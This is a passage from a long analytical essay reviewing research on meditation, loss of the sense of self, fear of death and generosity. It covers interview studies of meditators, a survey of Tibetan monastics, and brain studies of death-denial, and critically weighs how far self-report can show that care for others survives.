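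The interviewers asked open questions, such as what experiences had resulted from meditation and how these had affected the person's life. The researchers sorted the answers into 59 categories. Of the practitioners, 78 per cent reported a change in motivation or goals, and 32 per cent reported a change in empathic or affiliative feelings. Emotional flattening or detachment was reported by 17 per cent, and 18 per cent said they had lost pleasure in things or the drive to pursue them.

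These percentages don't show how common such changes are among meditators, because the team sought out people with difficult experiences, who are far more common in the sample than in an ordinary meditation hall. The interviewers also generally didn't ask about particular effects, so each figure counts only the people who brought the subject up. People might have left out changes that seemed too small to mention, such as becoming slightly kinder, or that they didn't want to discuss, such as no longer missing their parents.

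The 78 per cent figure would be the most relevant to whether values survive, but the category combines changes in every direction. It would include both someone who left a law firm to work in a hospice and someone who left a family to live in a monastery. Lindahl and colleagues add only that these changes often came with changes in worldview, which 48 per cent reported, and in social life.

The figure for empathy is also hard to interpret, because the category covers feeling more empathy or sharing other people's emotions, and sharing an emotion is different from caring about the person feeling it. One Theravāda practitioner, quoted in Lindahl and Britton's later analysis, lost any sense of personal space. When people came near, he felt them "in a painful way", as if they were inside him, but he was too disoriented to tell what they were feeling. A person like this might well avoid company.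 In the same sample, 30 per cent reported rage, anger or aggression, almost as many as reported changes in empathy, and only 7 per cent said they had become more sociable.

Of the 60 practitioners, 49 had practised loving-kindness or compassion meditation at some time, but only two named it among their main practices when their difficulties began. These exercises therefore probably did not cause most of the experiences directly. However, nearly everyone knew how Buddhists hope to feel about others and could use that knowledge to interpret what happened.

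### Six changes in the sense of self

For their 2019 analysis, Lindahl and Britton added eight practitioners from a follow-up study, bringing the total to 68. Of these, 49 described a change in their sense of self, though the interviewers never asked about it directly. The researchers distinguished six types of change, and most people reported more than one. They also recorded whether each change came with impairment, meaning difficulty with usual social, work or leisure activities.

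| What changed | What people described | Number reporting it | Number impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative self | Their life story or personality no longer seemed to hold together | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| Ownership | Thoughts, emotions or body parts did not feel like theirs | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Agency | Actions happened without anyone doing them | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| Embodiment | They felt located outside the body or in an unusual part of it | 16 | 7 (44%) |
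| Boundaries | The line between themselves and other people or things weakened or moved | 34 | 8 (24%) |
| Basic self | They felt that they did not exist or were not there | 14 | 7 (50%) |

The paper's text describes loss of basic self as the change most likely to bring distress and impairment. This is true of distress, but changes in the narrative self rank slightly higher for impairment. The groups are so small that one more impaired person could reverse that order. The contrast with boundary changes is larger and probably more reliable.

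People who reported more types of change were also more often impaired. The correlation was 0.35, so the number of types accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in impairment. Tradition, gender, being on retreat, and a history of trauma or psychiatric illness did not predict impairment. Losing more of the self may do more damage, or people who had a worse time may describe it at greater length. Either way, the correlation counts against the expectation that the suffering stops once the self has gone completely.

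Boundary changes were the most common type and the least disabling, but also the least clear cases of losing a self. A Zen practitioner raking leaves suddenly felt that the rake, the ground, the trees and the sky were all "me". He took this as confirmation of no-self, but it also fits Sascha Fink's suggestion that the self seems to expand in such experiences. On that reading, if he had looked after the trees, he would have been protecting what he felt was part of himself.

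The losses of basic self are more relevant to whether values survive, and some of them were terrible. One woman went on a retreat where, she said, the teaching was all about no-self. Afterwards, on a two-block walk home, she became too frightened to take another step. She felt unconnected to the ground and thought nobody could really see her. She had agoraphobia for the next nine years.

She had been taught the no-self doctrine and was still terrified, which counts against the idea that monks stay calm, where patients with depersonalisation panic, only because they have learned to see the loss of self as an insight. But a weekend or a week of teaching is much less than a monk's training, so longer preparation might still make the difference. Her fear also suggests that someone who no longer feels that she exists can still be concerned for herself.

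Two women in the study give some reason to think that losing one's life story may affect care for others, even though it sounds like a milder change. One forgot her own name during a retreat. When people mentioned a kind of ice cream they liked, she wondered how they could know that. The other felt that her personality had disintegrated "into dust", and no longer believed the things people tell themselves to make life seem worthwhile. Neither woman mentions anyone close to her in the words quoted, but it is hard to see how someone who no longer knew what she liked could still be sure whom she loved.

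### A mother of two

Participant 12, a Theravāda meditator with two young children, felt that she was eight to ten inches to the right of her body and could not get back in. Her body worked perfectly and her mind reasonably well, but for a year she felt nothing for her children. She still put them to bed, kissed them and went through all the other routines. She compared the year to a "hell realm", a place of torment in Buddhist cosmology, and herself to the living dead.

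Whether the mother kept her values depends on which part of loving a child we mean. She no longer felt the warmth, but she continued the actions. She also seems to have kept her conviction that her children matter, because when she explained what had suffered, she talked about being unable to connect with them. She would have had less reason to mind that if she had stopped valuing them.

That reading may be too generous. Numbness is horrible in itself, so it could have distressed her even if she didn't care what it meant for the children. She could also have kept up a bedtime routine out of habit long after the feeling behind it had gone. A better test would be a situation that no routine covered, such as a child with a high fever at night or a teacher ringing to say that one of them was being bullied. If she dealt with it, she was acting on something other than habit. Lindahl and Britton's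 account describes only routines.

The Buddha praised Saṅgāmaji, the monk who would not look at his baby son, for feeling no delight when his family came. This woman felt no delight either, but she called it hell, and unlike him she still fed and kissed her children. By the story's standard her year was an unfinished achievement, but almost any parent, including her, would call it a disaster in which she behaved well.

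However, her case is poor evidence that losing the self destroys love, because she hadn't lost her sense of self. She had a definite sense of where she was and badly wanted to be somewhere else, so Lindahl and Britton class her experience as a change in embodiment. The account also doesn't mention any new belief about persons. Her emotional numbness and feeling of being outside her body resemble clinical depersonalisation, and may have the same cause.

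Her case does show that a mother can go on looking after her children for a year without the feelings of caring, even though she still knows who they are. A researcher who counted the meals she cooked and the stories she read would have found no change. A scale that measures impairment by usual activities might also have missed the change that mattered most to her.

### Martin's interviews on lasting loss of self

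The people in Jeffery Martin's study were much happier. Steven Byrnes uses Martin's label, persistent non-symbolic experience, for awakening. *Clusters of Individuals Experiences form a Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experiences in Adults* (Martin, 2020) describes interviews with 319 people who said they had lived in such a state for at least a year, and for about ten years on average. Martin travelled to meet them over three years, and most interviews lasted six to twelve hours.

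Martin sorted most of these people into four groups, which he calls locations to avoid suggesting that one is better than another.

| Location | Sense of self | Emotion | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger than the body, but still a centre of experience | Good and bad; bad feelings pass quickly | Normal |
| 2 | No centre; seeing without a "seer" | Increasingly positive | "No doer", but some choices feel right |
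| 3 | A faint self that merges with God or a universal consciousness | One constant mixture of impersonal compassion, joy and love | Normal |
| 4 | None | None, though some people mention frustration | None; life simply unfolds |

Compassion is strongest at Location 3, where a faint self remains. At Location 4, where people say the self is entirely gone, the compassion is gone too. Christians who moved from Location 3 to Location 4 also lost their sense of God or Christ. Some of those who went further said love came back, but when Martin asked what it was like, their answers often sounded nothing like what most people mean by love. If these reports are accurate, felt love for everyone either disappears with a complete loss of self or survives only in a form that is hard to recognise.

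The people at Location 4 did not regard this as a loss, and almost everyone in the study said they wouldn't go back. But people tended to think their own location was the best, whichever it was. Some who moved forward and then back preferred the earlier state once they had returned to it, and could explain why they had thought differently in between. The approval of people at Location 4 therefore can't show that their values survived, because someone whose old values had been replaced would presumably approve of the new ones too.

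Martin asked about the sense of self, thought, emotion, perception and memory, and family love comes up only in passing. Tense family situations could disturb people's peace, and even at Location 3 the death of a child could reduce it for a while, which suggests that some particular attachment remained. Some people left disturbing situations, in some cases through divorce. Others stayed, and their reactions faded over two weeks to seven years. A husband whose irritation with his wife has faded may have become more patient, or he may care less about what she does, and she would be the best person to ask which it is.

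Martin reports considerable continuity. People generally kept their mannerisms, hobbies, tastes in food and political views. Environmentalists usually remained environmentalists, although they now also felt that everything was fundamentally all right. Some people at Location 4 said they were unable to make decisions, yet one was studying for a doctorate, another was building a career as a professor and a third advised institutions at a high level. We would expect this if Byrnes is right that motivation never depended on the concept of an inner agent.

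Many participants never told their families and friends about the change, and said that nobody seemed to notice much. Relatives who don't know about the change would be good witnesses, since they have no theory about awakening to confirm. But Martin mostly relied on the participants to report what their relatives thought.

On the few occasions when Martin checked a participant's account with someone else, the two accounts differed. One participant, a retired doctor at Location 2 whom Martin had known for more than 20 years, lost his father and his sister within about a week and was having serious trouble with one of his children. Over dinner he told Martin that he felt deeply peaceful. Meanwhile, another researcher questioned the doctor's girlfriend at the bar. She had noticed that he was sleeping badly, had a poor appetite, was tense, had less interest in sex and was in a different mood.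 He had noticed none of this, despite his medical training. Martin found the same disagreement with two other participants under stress.

The doctor had symptoms like those of a grieving man, including insomnia that he overlooked. He may have been more attached to his family than he realised, so other people who report calm detachment may also be less detached than they think. But people could just as easily overlook their own coldness, and report boundless compassion while snapping at their children.

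People near Location 4 often said that they could hardly remember their lives, but in conversation Martin found that they could. They did seem to forget appointments, though they kept up their routines. Martin gives the example of a parent who reliably fetches a child from school every day but forgets a visit to the doctor. Many of them had put up lists on televisions, on doors and beside toilets, so they evidently wanted to remember these things. Still, much of looking after people involves remembering one-off things, and friends might feel neglected even if the person cared as much as before.

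About 14 per cent of Martin's participants, or some 45 people, had never meditated or practised contemplative prayer. How these people treated others could help separate the effects of losing the sense of self from those of training in compassion, but Martin doesn't report on them separately. He also gave participants standard questionnaires on personality and well-being, but has not published the results because, he says, they showed nothing exceptional.

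The study has other weaknesses. Martin alone conducted the interviews and devised the categories. He published the paper in a journal hosted by the California Institute of Integral Studies, where he did his doctorate. He has also sold courses meant to bring people into these states, so he has a financial reason to describe them as desirable. That makes his less flattering findings, such as the doctor's unnoticed grief, easier to believe than his reports of well-being.

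He also left out most of the people whose state had ended. He heard from 17 of them but did not interview them in full. Nine had lost it during extreme stress. One woman had felt her usual equanimity for five years, until her father died, her son became so ill that he was unlikely to survive, and her husband left her. She seems to have remained attached to her family throughout her loss of self.

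### Brief dissolution and sudden insight

Martin's participants and the Brown team's give opposite impressions of what losing a self is like. An experiment in Israel helps explain how they could both be right. In *Self-Boundary Dissolution in Meditation*, Nave, Trautwein and colleagues (2021) trained 46 meditators for three weeks. Each meditator then lay in a scanner that recorded the brain's magnetic fields and alternated, in one-minute periods, between feeling their boundaries clearly and letting them dissolve. Afterwards, an interviewer spent about half an hour asking each of them exactly what they had experienced.

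Of the 46 meditators, seven reported that the distinction between themselves and what they perceived had disappeared, while 23 noticed no change of that kind. Letting go and relaxing dissolved the boundaries of the self better than trying to push them outwards, and people with more hours of practice tended to dissolve them further. The experience was pleasant for 29 people and highly unpleasant for four, one of whom compared it to opening a door and finding a jungle far below. Pleasantness was not significantly related to how far the boundaries had dissolved.

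Lindahl and Britton found more impairment among people whose sense of self changed in more ways. But the Israeli volunteers had no active psychiatric disorder, had chosen to dissolve their boundaries, and knew they would be told to stop within a minute. Losing the self deeply may be harmless as long as people can get it back, and very harmful if they can't. If so, how people go on to treat others depends less on how deeply they lose the self than on whether they can still feel ordinary concern when someone needs it.

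Some of the volunteers described feelings of love and connection, which may have come from the loss of boundaries. Others deliberately remembered or imagined something that made them feel love or tranquillity because this helped the boundaries dissolve, so love can evidently also come first. Nave and colleagues did not test whether anyone was more helpful after leaving the scanner.

For *Intense Meditation-Related Experiences (IMREs) and Perceived Impacts on Self and Worldview*, Wood, Kock and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 meditators about intense experiences from the past five years. For one of them, whom they call Diego, love also came before a peaceful loss of self. While practising self-inquiry, he found himself in an empty void without a body. He was more frightened than he had ever been and felt that he was about to be snuffed out. Later, as he hugged his wife, his sense of self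 seemed to burst into a love that was willing to sacrifice its own identity. When he next lost his sense of self in meditation, he met it peacefully.

By his own account, Diego lost his sense of self more than once and was terrified the first time but not the last. His fear for himself faded when he came to see losing himself as a form of love, and he had presumably learned about love from his marriage rather than from the void. This is one of the few reports in which an existing attachment seems to help someone through the loss of the self. It comes closer to showing a value surviving that loss than anything in Martin's paper does, though it rests on one man's memory of a few moments.

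Two other people in the same study came to opposite conclusions about whether souls exist. A woman called Dorothy was meditating during a family crisis when she saw a bright light above her with no physical source. It frightened her until she felt that it was full of love, and she concluded that she should go through life with love, empathy and compassion. She was also convinced that her father's soul had survived his death. A man called Alexander, who had felt his body dissolve into the room, became sure that nobody has a soul. Intense experiences in meditation evidently don't lead everyone to the no-self view, and Dorothy embraced compassion while believing in souls.

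One mother said that meditation had made her more patient with her children. She had started after a break-up, when she was stressed and sleeping badly, and she said she now slept well, which would be enough to explain the patience. Another woman had a beautiful few minutes of meditation and then spent three months in a state she called trauma, during which she woke up screaming at everyone. Wood and colleagues used questionnaires to choose interviewees whose experiences were intense and central to their identities, so someone who went through a similar three months without finding any meaning in them would have been less likely to qualify.

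### What self-report can establish

The four groups of researchers selected people too differently for their results to be pooled. The Brown team looked for people who had had difficult experiences, Nave and colleagues for healthy volunteers who could control their meditation, and Wood and colleagues for people whose experiences had come to matter to them. Martin required participants to belong to a community that supported their claims. A community would probably hesitate to recognise someone who had become noticeably unkind, although Buddhist groups have vouched for teachers who abused their students. If kindness helped people get into Martin's sample, their kindness is weak evidence about the effects of losing the self.

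Doctrine also affects how people describe an experience, and perhaps the experience itself. Martin found that Buddhists often spoke of spaciousness where Christians spoke of union with God. Nave and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having interviewers ask about particular moments and steer participants away from beliefs and theories. They still had to discard the answers about whether experiences felt like one's own, partly because participants kept using Buddhist jargon. When a Buddhist says that compassion arose as the self fell away, they may be reporting what they observed or repeating what a teacher has often told them.

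Nobody measured how these people treated others before their sense of self changed, so they had to rely on memory, a problem that more careful interviewing won't solve. In Martin's study, the change had happened about ten years earlier on average, and many people considered it a major event in their lives. Someone who believes they have awakened has a reason to remember their former self as more selfish than it was. Lindahl and colleagues also noticed that the longer ago the experience was, the harder it was for people to separate what had happened from how they later came to understand it.

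Interviews are much better evidence that something can happen than of how often or why it does. The Brown team also interviewed teachers and clinicians, who had seen 56 of the 59 kinds of experience in their own students or patients, so a few unusual people did not simply invent them. Some reports are also more believable because the speaker would not want them to be true. Participant 12 had no obvious reason to invent a year without feeling for her children. Her account is enough to refute the claim that a parent who keeps looking after a child must still feel love for it.

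The interviews similarly support a modest version of the argument that values survive the loss of a sense of self. Some people report no sense of being a self, yet they hold down jobs, fetch their children from school and worry about the climate. It is much less clear that they care about others as they did before, or that losing the sense of self made them care more.

Martin mentions a later phase of his research in which a four-month programme of meditation and positive psychology exercises brought people into the state he studies. Since these people had not yet changed when they signed up, he could have asked their partners, children and friends how the participants behaved at the start, and asked again a year after the programme ended.

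## A survey of Tibetan monks and nuns on death and generosity

Most of Martin's participants had lost the feeling of being someone, whatever they believed about persons. Monks and nuns in training at Tibetan monasteries are closer to the opposite case. They study no-self and readily affirm it, but they haven't meditated as much as their tradition considers necessary to lose that feeling. If accepting the doctrine is enough to change what people care about, they should show that change.

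*Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) surveyed Tibetan monks and nuns at Byalkuppe and Mundgod in southern India. It compared them with lay Tibetans in northern India, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus around Varanasi, and Christian and nonreligious Americans recruited online. Thirty senior Tibetan monastic scholars were also asked to answer as a good Buddhist should, rather than for themselves.

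The researchers predicted that the people who most strongly denied a lasting self would fear death least and be most willing to give up some of their own life for a stranger. Śāntideva and Parfit had both given them reason to expect this. One of the four researchers, Jay Garfield, argues that belief in a self leads to egoism, so hostility to Buddhism can hardly explain what they found.

### How firmly the monastics denied the self

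For the first measure, 520 people rated how connected they felt to their future selves. They were told to think about their personality, temperament, likes and dislikes, beliefs, values, ambitions and ideals, and then to rate the person they expected to be in a week, a year and five years from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("exactly the same"). Americans averaged 78.7 across the three periods. Hindus, Bhutanese and lay Tibetans averaged between 49 and 57, and the monastics averaged 6.1. All 60 monastics answered 0 for the five-year question.

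That last result is hard to read as a forecast. The list includes beliefs and ideals, and a monk in training presumably expects to be a Buddhist in five years. If sixty people had each thought about how they were likely to change, they would not all have answered zero. The monastics probably applied a doctrine to the question, so their answers are good evidence that they assert the doctrine but weaker evidence of how they picture their own future. Some may also have been confused by the zero itself. *Assessing anxiety in high-altitude Tibetan communities* reports that a few people who tried out a Tibetan version of a standard anxiety questionnaire misunderstood "0" or took it to mean a missing answer, so the scale was renumbered to start at 1.

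For the second measure, the same people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that some essential core of them stays exactly the same throughout life, and that their core self would be exactly the same in a year. The monastics averaged 1.71, which was not statistically different from the 1.53 that the scholars prescribed. Americans averaged 5.45 and Hindus 5.38. High scores would be expected of people whose religions teach that there is a soul, but nonreligious Americans gave much the same answers as Christian ones.

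The researchers then offered a checklist of ten reasons not to fear death. One was that no self stays the same over time anyway, and 95 per cent of the monastics said it reassured them. But 67 per cent of the Hindus, who firmly believed in a core self, also ticked it. The item is therefore limited evidence of belief in no-self, since people may tick a consoling sentence without believing it.

An earlier report on the same research, by Garfield and colleagues, describes a less direct test. Participants heard about scientists who alter a horse until it has the typical features of a deer, and a tie until it has those of shoelaces. Americans and Hindus were much more likely to say that the horse was still a horse than that the tie was still a tie, which suggests that they thought animals have a hidden essence. Lay Tibetans did the same, but the difference was much smaller among monastics. Monastic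 education doesn't cover cases like these, so it had evidently changed how monastics judged new ones. But they had time to reason about the answer, and the test doesn't show how they would feel about being altered themselves.

### Fear of losing what they denied

The researchers measured fear with the Fear of Personal Death scale, which lists 31 reasons why dying in a year might be frightening. Some concern family and friends, unfinished goals or punishment in the hereafter. Four concern self-annihilation, including "the loss and destruction of the self" and the destruction of one's personality. A Buddhist who has accepted no-self should find these four reasons especially weak. The scholars agreed and put the ideal score for them at 2.23 out of 7.

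The 300 monastics who took the scale averaged 5.74 on these items, and no other group averaged more than 3.63. The monastics feared the annihilation of the self more than any other group did, although they denied that the self exists. They were no more afraid of other aspects of death than most other groups were.

Older Hindus and Americans feared self-annihilation less than younger ones did, but the researchers found no such trend in any Buddhist group, so the survey provides no evidence that the monastics' fear decreases with age.

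Garfield and colleagues concluded that for anyone hoping to become less fearful and less selfish, "a little Buddhism may be worse than none at all". The published figures don't fit that conclusion well. Lay Tibetans, who have a little Buddhism in the sense that they grew up with it, had the lowest average fear score of any group that answered for itself, 3.04. The people who were afraid had learned a good deal of Buddhist doctrine but had not meditated much.

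### The last dose of medicine

The generosity task resembles the painkiller example, but with higher stakes. Participants imagined they had a disease that would kill them in six months. A single dose of medicine would give them another six months. If they declined it, the dose would go to a stranger with the same disease, someone very much like them whom they would never meet. They made this choice ten times, with the stranger's gain ranging from a month or less to more than five years.

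Among the monastics, 72.1 per cent kept the medicine every time, compared with 34.3 per cent of Hindus, 31.2 per cent of nonreligious Americans and 25.7 per cent of American Christians. Someone who won't give up six months of their own life to give a stranger five years values each of the stranger's months at less than a tenth of one of their own. Most of the monastics could value a stranger's months much less than that, since the task didn't test whether they would refuse an even larger benefit to the stranger.

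| Group | Connectedness (0–100) | Core self (1–7) | No-self as a comfort | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| American Christians | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 25.7% |
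| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31.2% |
| Scholars' ideal | Not asked | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 | Not asked |

The medicine was imaginary, so nobody had to give anything up. Also, no lay Buddhists did this task, so we can't tell whether the monastics' answers came from their training or from something they share with other Tibetans in exile.

The checks for careless answers would have missed a participant who misunderstood the form and ticked "keep" ten times, which earned the highest possible score for selfishness. The researchers dropped 73 Americans because their choices were incoherent, such as giving the medicine away for a small benefit to the stranger but keeping it when the benefit was larger. Ten identical answers are coherent, so they would not have been dropped. There is no particular reason to think that many monastics made this mistake,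 but ten identical answers are easier to produce by accident than a deliberate switch from keeping to giving at two years.

### Candour, usefulness and translation

Nichols and colleagues consider whether the monastics were just more honest, since perhaps most people would keep the medicine and only monastics admit it. That would require three separate comparison groups to be less honest than the monastics, which the researchers see no reason to suspect. Recitation might explain the monastics' answers about the self, which were almost exactly what a good Buddhist should say. It is a less likely explanation for their answers about fear, which were the opposite of what a good Buddhist should say, because people rarely recite something that would disappoint their teachers.

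A monk might also keep the medicine out of impartial care, because he thinks his life does more good than the average person's. He has vows to keep and perhaps students to teach, and six more months of that could benefit many people. But the instructions describe the stranger as very much like the participant, so a monk who took them literally should have pictured another monk, whose five years would do more good than his own six months. Confidence in his usefulness also wouldn't explain why he dreads the destruction of his self. The researchers suggest repeating the task with a fellow Buddhist as the recipient, and measuring what people actually do.

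Problems with the translation and the layout of the forms are harder to dismiss. Bilingual assistants translated the questions, independent evaluators compared the versions, and people who spoke only the local language confirmed that they could follow them. These checks should have caught wrong words, but they might have missed confusion about the direction of the scale. On the statements about a core self, 1 meant strong disagreement, whereas on the fear scale 1 meant "totally correct". The researchers later reversed the fear scores so that higher numbers meant more fear, so the monastics' average of 5.74 was 2.26 on the forms. If the monastics had assumed that a low number meant little fear, as it had meant little belief in a core self, their true average would be 2.26, almost the same as the scholars' ideal.

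This coincidence is a concern, but a misreading of the scale probably doesn't fully explain the result. The senior scholars came from the same tradition and used the scale as expected. The monastics also stood out on the medicine task, which didn't use the scale. Nichols and colleagues argue that the fear result is not a fluke because the two tasks agree and the monastics came from two monasteries far apart. Still, a yes-or-no version of the four questions would be an easy way to remove the doubt.

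Nobody appears to have repeated the survey in a monastery in any form. The closest to a replication is the Bhutanese sample, which the team added later to check its Tibetan results. The Bhutanese also denied a core self, but their fear of self-annihilation was not significantly higher than that of Hindus or Americans. They were lay people, so their results can't confirm or refute a finding about monastics.

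### A sense of self that doctrine leaves alone

The researchers favor the explanation that the monastics believe in no-self but still feel like the same person from year to year, and that memory sustains this feeling. People remember past events and imagine future ones from a first-person point of view, and studying philosophy doesn't stop this. Someone who has changed enormously since their first kiss will still have the impression that it happened to *them*.

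The researchers illustrate this with Tibetan religious autobiographies, whose authors officially describe only conventional persons. In the most famous, *The Life of Milarepa*, the saint recalls returning to his family home and finding human bones in a heap of rags. When he realised that they were his mother's, he could not think or speak for grief. He describes this as something that happened to him, without the detachment one would expect if he regarded the man in the ruins as a different bundle of events. The story also shows a son's love for his mother, and Tibetan Buddhists revere Milarepa. But Buddhists have also admired detachment from relatives, as in the story of Saṅgāmaji.

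Memory can explain why the monastics would fear death as much as everyone else, but not why they feared it much more, since everyone has memories. The researchers therefore suggest that doctrine may fail to remove the feeling of continuity within a life but succeed in destroying the belief that a self continues into the next one. Christians and Hindus expect to survive death as the same soul. Monastics feel just as much like lasting selves but have learned that no such self will survive, so death looks like the end of the only self they have any conviction about.

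Two of the survey's other results make this second step doubtful. The monastics believed in life after death as much as the other religious groups did. They may expect rebirth without expecting to be the one reborn, but the survey had no question about that. Nonreligious Americans, many of whom presumably expect to cease completely, averaged only 3.33 on fear of self-annihilation, so that expectation alone evidently doesn't terrify people. Monastics may think about their own annihilation far more often than American atheists do, which would sustain the fear, though no one has tested this.

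Monastics in the same area describe the effects of thinking about death differently. *Death and Happiness* (Namdul, 2025) draws on 18 months of fieldwork among Tibetan refugees in South India, partly at Mundgod. Monastics there told Namdul that contemplating impermanence and interdependence produces "heart power", a mental strength that protects them against fear of death and helps them develop compassion. Their models were old practitioners who had prepared for death over a lifetime. One teacher contrasted a practitioner who dies confidently, with complete clarity, with a person who dies full of attachment or anger. This teacher would not be surprised that a novice scored 5.74, because a novice has barely begun to prepare.

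Jarrett (2018) reports in *Is death still frightening if you believe the self is an illusion?* that the surveyed monastics meditated every day. However, none was a long-term meditator, and Nichols and colleagues leave to future research whether highly experienced meditators fear self-annihilation less. Their explanation, limited meditation experience, matches Tsongkhapa's view that study removes only philosophical self-grasping. It also gives Buddhists a way to discount an awkward result, so it needs a test that could show that experienced meditators fear self-annihilation just as much.

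### What experienced meditators' brains do with the word "death"

A series of brain studies by Yair Dor-Ziderman and colleagues comes closest to such a test. The first, *Prediction-based neural mechanisms for shielding the self from existential threat* (2019), measured an automatic brain response in ordinary people. Each participant lay in a brain scanner and saw a word that was either related to death or merely unpleasant. Beneath the word, the participant's own face or a stranger's flashed up three to six times, followed by a blend of the two faces. The brain normally registers such an unexpected change within about 300 milliseconds.

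In ordinary people, this response appeared when either their own face or a stranger's followed an unpleasant word. After a death word, it appeared for a stranger's face but not for their own. The researchers call this death-denial because they think the brain treats death as something that happens to other people and disregards signals that connect it with oneself.

For *Training the embodied self in its impermanence* (2025), the team gave the task to 38 experienced meditators from an earlier project on self-dissolution. The response was present even when the meditators' own faces followed a death word, which confirmed the team's prediction that their brains would be less defensive about death. The response was also linked to how they had experienced losing their boundaries in the laboratory. According to *Understanding the brain mechanisms of death-denial for fostering mindfulness-based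 existential resilience*, a report to the project's funder, meditators who had found the dissolution pleasant showed more of this acceptance of death, while the depth of the dissolution made no difference.

Dor-Ziderman, David and Berkovich-Ohana (2025), in *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users*, then tested 50 people who had taken ayahuasca, a strong Amazonian psychedelic, at an average of 58 ceremonies. Nearly all remembered at least one powerful experience of the self dissolving. Yet, as in ordinary people, the brain's response to their own face after a death word was missing. Even repeated temporary losses of self don't seem to be enough to change this. The researchers hypothesize that meditation differs because it trains attention. Their comparison is limited because the laboratory had scanned the groups at different times, and because people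 who keep taking ayahuasca for years are an unusual group.

The brain response is a poor substitute for a measure of fear, so comparing these results with the Tibetan survey doesn't show that practice succeeds where doctrine fails. Dor-Ziderman and colleagues used the same fear scale as the Tibetan survey, in a yes-or-no form, and the ayahuasca users reported less fear of death than the meditators, even though their brain responses showed denial. Within the ayahuasca group, the strength of the brain response was unrelated to fear or anxiety about death. According to the funder's report, the usual pattern of denial also broke down during the Covid-19 pandemic in people who had never meditated, which the report attributes to prolonged terror. If both peace and terror can produce the same change in brain response, the change alone doesn't show that someone has come to terms with dying.

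The meditators' beliefs are a further complication, because most were fairly certain that consciousness continues after death. Mattiussi and Tressoldi's *Advanced Meditators’ Meaning, Sense, and Emotions Related to the End of Life* reports that, of 45 long-term meditators interviewed, 40 per cent expected consciousness to persist and only 6.7 per cent expected it to stop, compared with 23 per cent of the general population. About 29 per cent saw death as natural and something to accept without fear. A meditator who is calm because they expect awareness to go on believes in something that lasts, which is close to what the doctrine of no-self denies. Belief in survival can't fully explain the scanner results, since the ayahuasca users were even more certain of it, but it might explain much of what meditators say.

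Other studies do link meditation to less fear of death. *Embracing change*, an overview of earlier findings in another paper on ayahuasca, reports that mindfulness training reduced people's stated fear of death in a trial by Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues (2022), *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality*. *Death anxiety as mediator* reports two studies in which people who had given up more of their desires were less anxious about death. Wanting less may matter more for fear of death than believing the right thing about the self. None of these studies included the choice about the last dose of medicine, so they don't show whether people who fear death less are also more willing to die for a stranger.

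### Where the monastics' self-concern went

Parfit thought that his view of personal identity could console people about death. *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* points out that whether it does is an empirical question, and treats the Tibetan survey as relevant evidence. The survey is at least good evidence that sincerely accepting no-self doesn't guarantee consolation. It also helps decide among the three explanations of how values might appear to survive a change of ontology.

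If the monastics had shifted their concern from a self to a causal stream, keeping the medicine would make sense, since the extra six months would belong to their own stream, but their fear of "the loss and destruction of the self" would not. They believe in an afterlife, so on their view the stream continues after death, and this loss should trouble them less than it troubles an atheist.

If the monastics' concern for their future had come to depend on memory and character, as Parfit's Moderate Claim would have it, they would have cared little about their own extra months. They said they would have almost nothing in common with their future selves. Their answers for one week, one year and five years averaged 6.1 out of 100, and since all the five-year answers were 0, the other two averaged about 9. If they cared about their future in that proportion, the six months they stood to gain from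 the medicine would be worth 6 × 0.09, or about 0.54 of a month. Even someone who gave a stranger's months a weight of only 0.1 would then hand over the medicine once the stranger stood to gain six months, because 6 × 0.1 is 0.6. Most of the monastics refused even when the stranger stood to gain more than five years.

Neither translation fits the monks' and nuns' answers, which look much more like those of people who still care about a self in the old way and have added a doctrine on top, as Wei Dai's engineer adds physics to an everyday picture of the family. But their high level of fear suggests that the doctrine had some effect on their feelings. If the researchers are right that it took away the hope of surviving as the same person, it may have removed a comfort while leaving their concern for the self in place.

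Śāntideva held that fear of annihilation and selfishness go together. Garfield and colleagues find some support for this, since the group with the most fear was also the least generous. But only one group stood out on both measures, which could be a coincidence. The evidence would be stronger if the most frightened individuals within the monastery were also the ones who kept the medicine.

The survey measured generosity only toward an imaginary stranger, and only when it meant giving up the participant's own life. Many of these monastics may be patient with novices and devoted to their parents, but such kindness would be weak evidence that care can survive the loss of the self, because they were afraid of losing the self and so apparently still felt they had one.

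## Experiments on belief in a lasting self, meditation and helping

The Tibetan monastics may have differed from the other groups in ways unrelated to their studies. An experiment can address this by randomly dividing similar people into groups, changing what some of them believe or practise, and giving everyone the same chance to help. Some psychologists have weakened people's expectation that they will remain the same person, usually with a short text, while others have taught people to meditate, for anything from fifteen minutes to nine months.

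Neither approach has yet shown what happens to people's care for others when they lose the sense of self. *Wisdom-Based Buddhist-Derived Meditation Practices for Prosocial Behaviour* (Furnell, Van Gordon and Elander, 2024) reviewed controlled studies of meditation courses that drew on Buddhist ideas about the self and measured prosocial behaviour, meaning action that benefits others. The reviewers found twelve papers published by December 2023 and concluded that such ideas help make people more prosocial. But two of the papers report on the same 332 people, most rely on questionnaires, and only one studied meditation on emptiness, the absence of any independent, permanent self.

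### Expecting to become someone else

Parfit thought it reasonable to care less about the parts of one's future to which one is less connected. Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky tested whether people do so in *On Intertemporal Selfishness* (2011). In one experiment, some students read that their defining features would change a great deal in early adulthood, while others read that they would stay much the same. Across the studies, people who felt less connected to their future selves were more impatient. They accepted smaller rewards to get them sooner, and wanted more compensation for waiting for a gift card. Shane Frederick had found little sign of such a link in 2003, when he compared people's patience with how similar they expected to be to their future selves, so the result may depend on how researchers measure connectedness.

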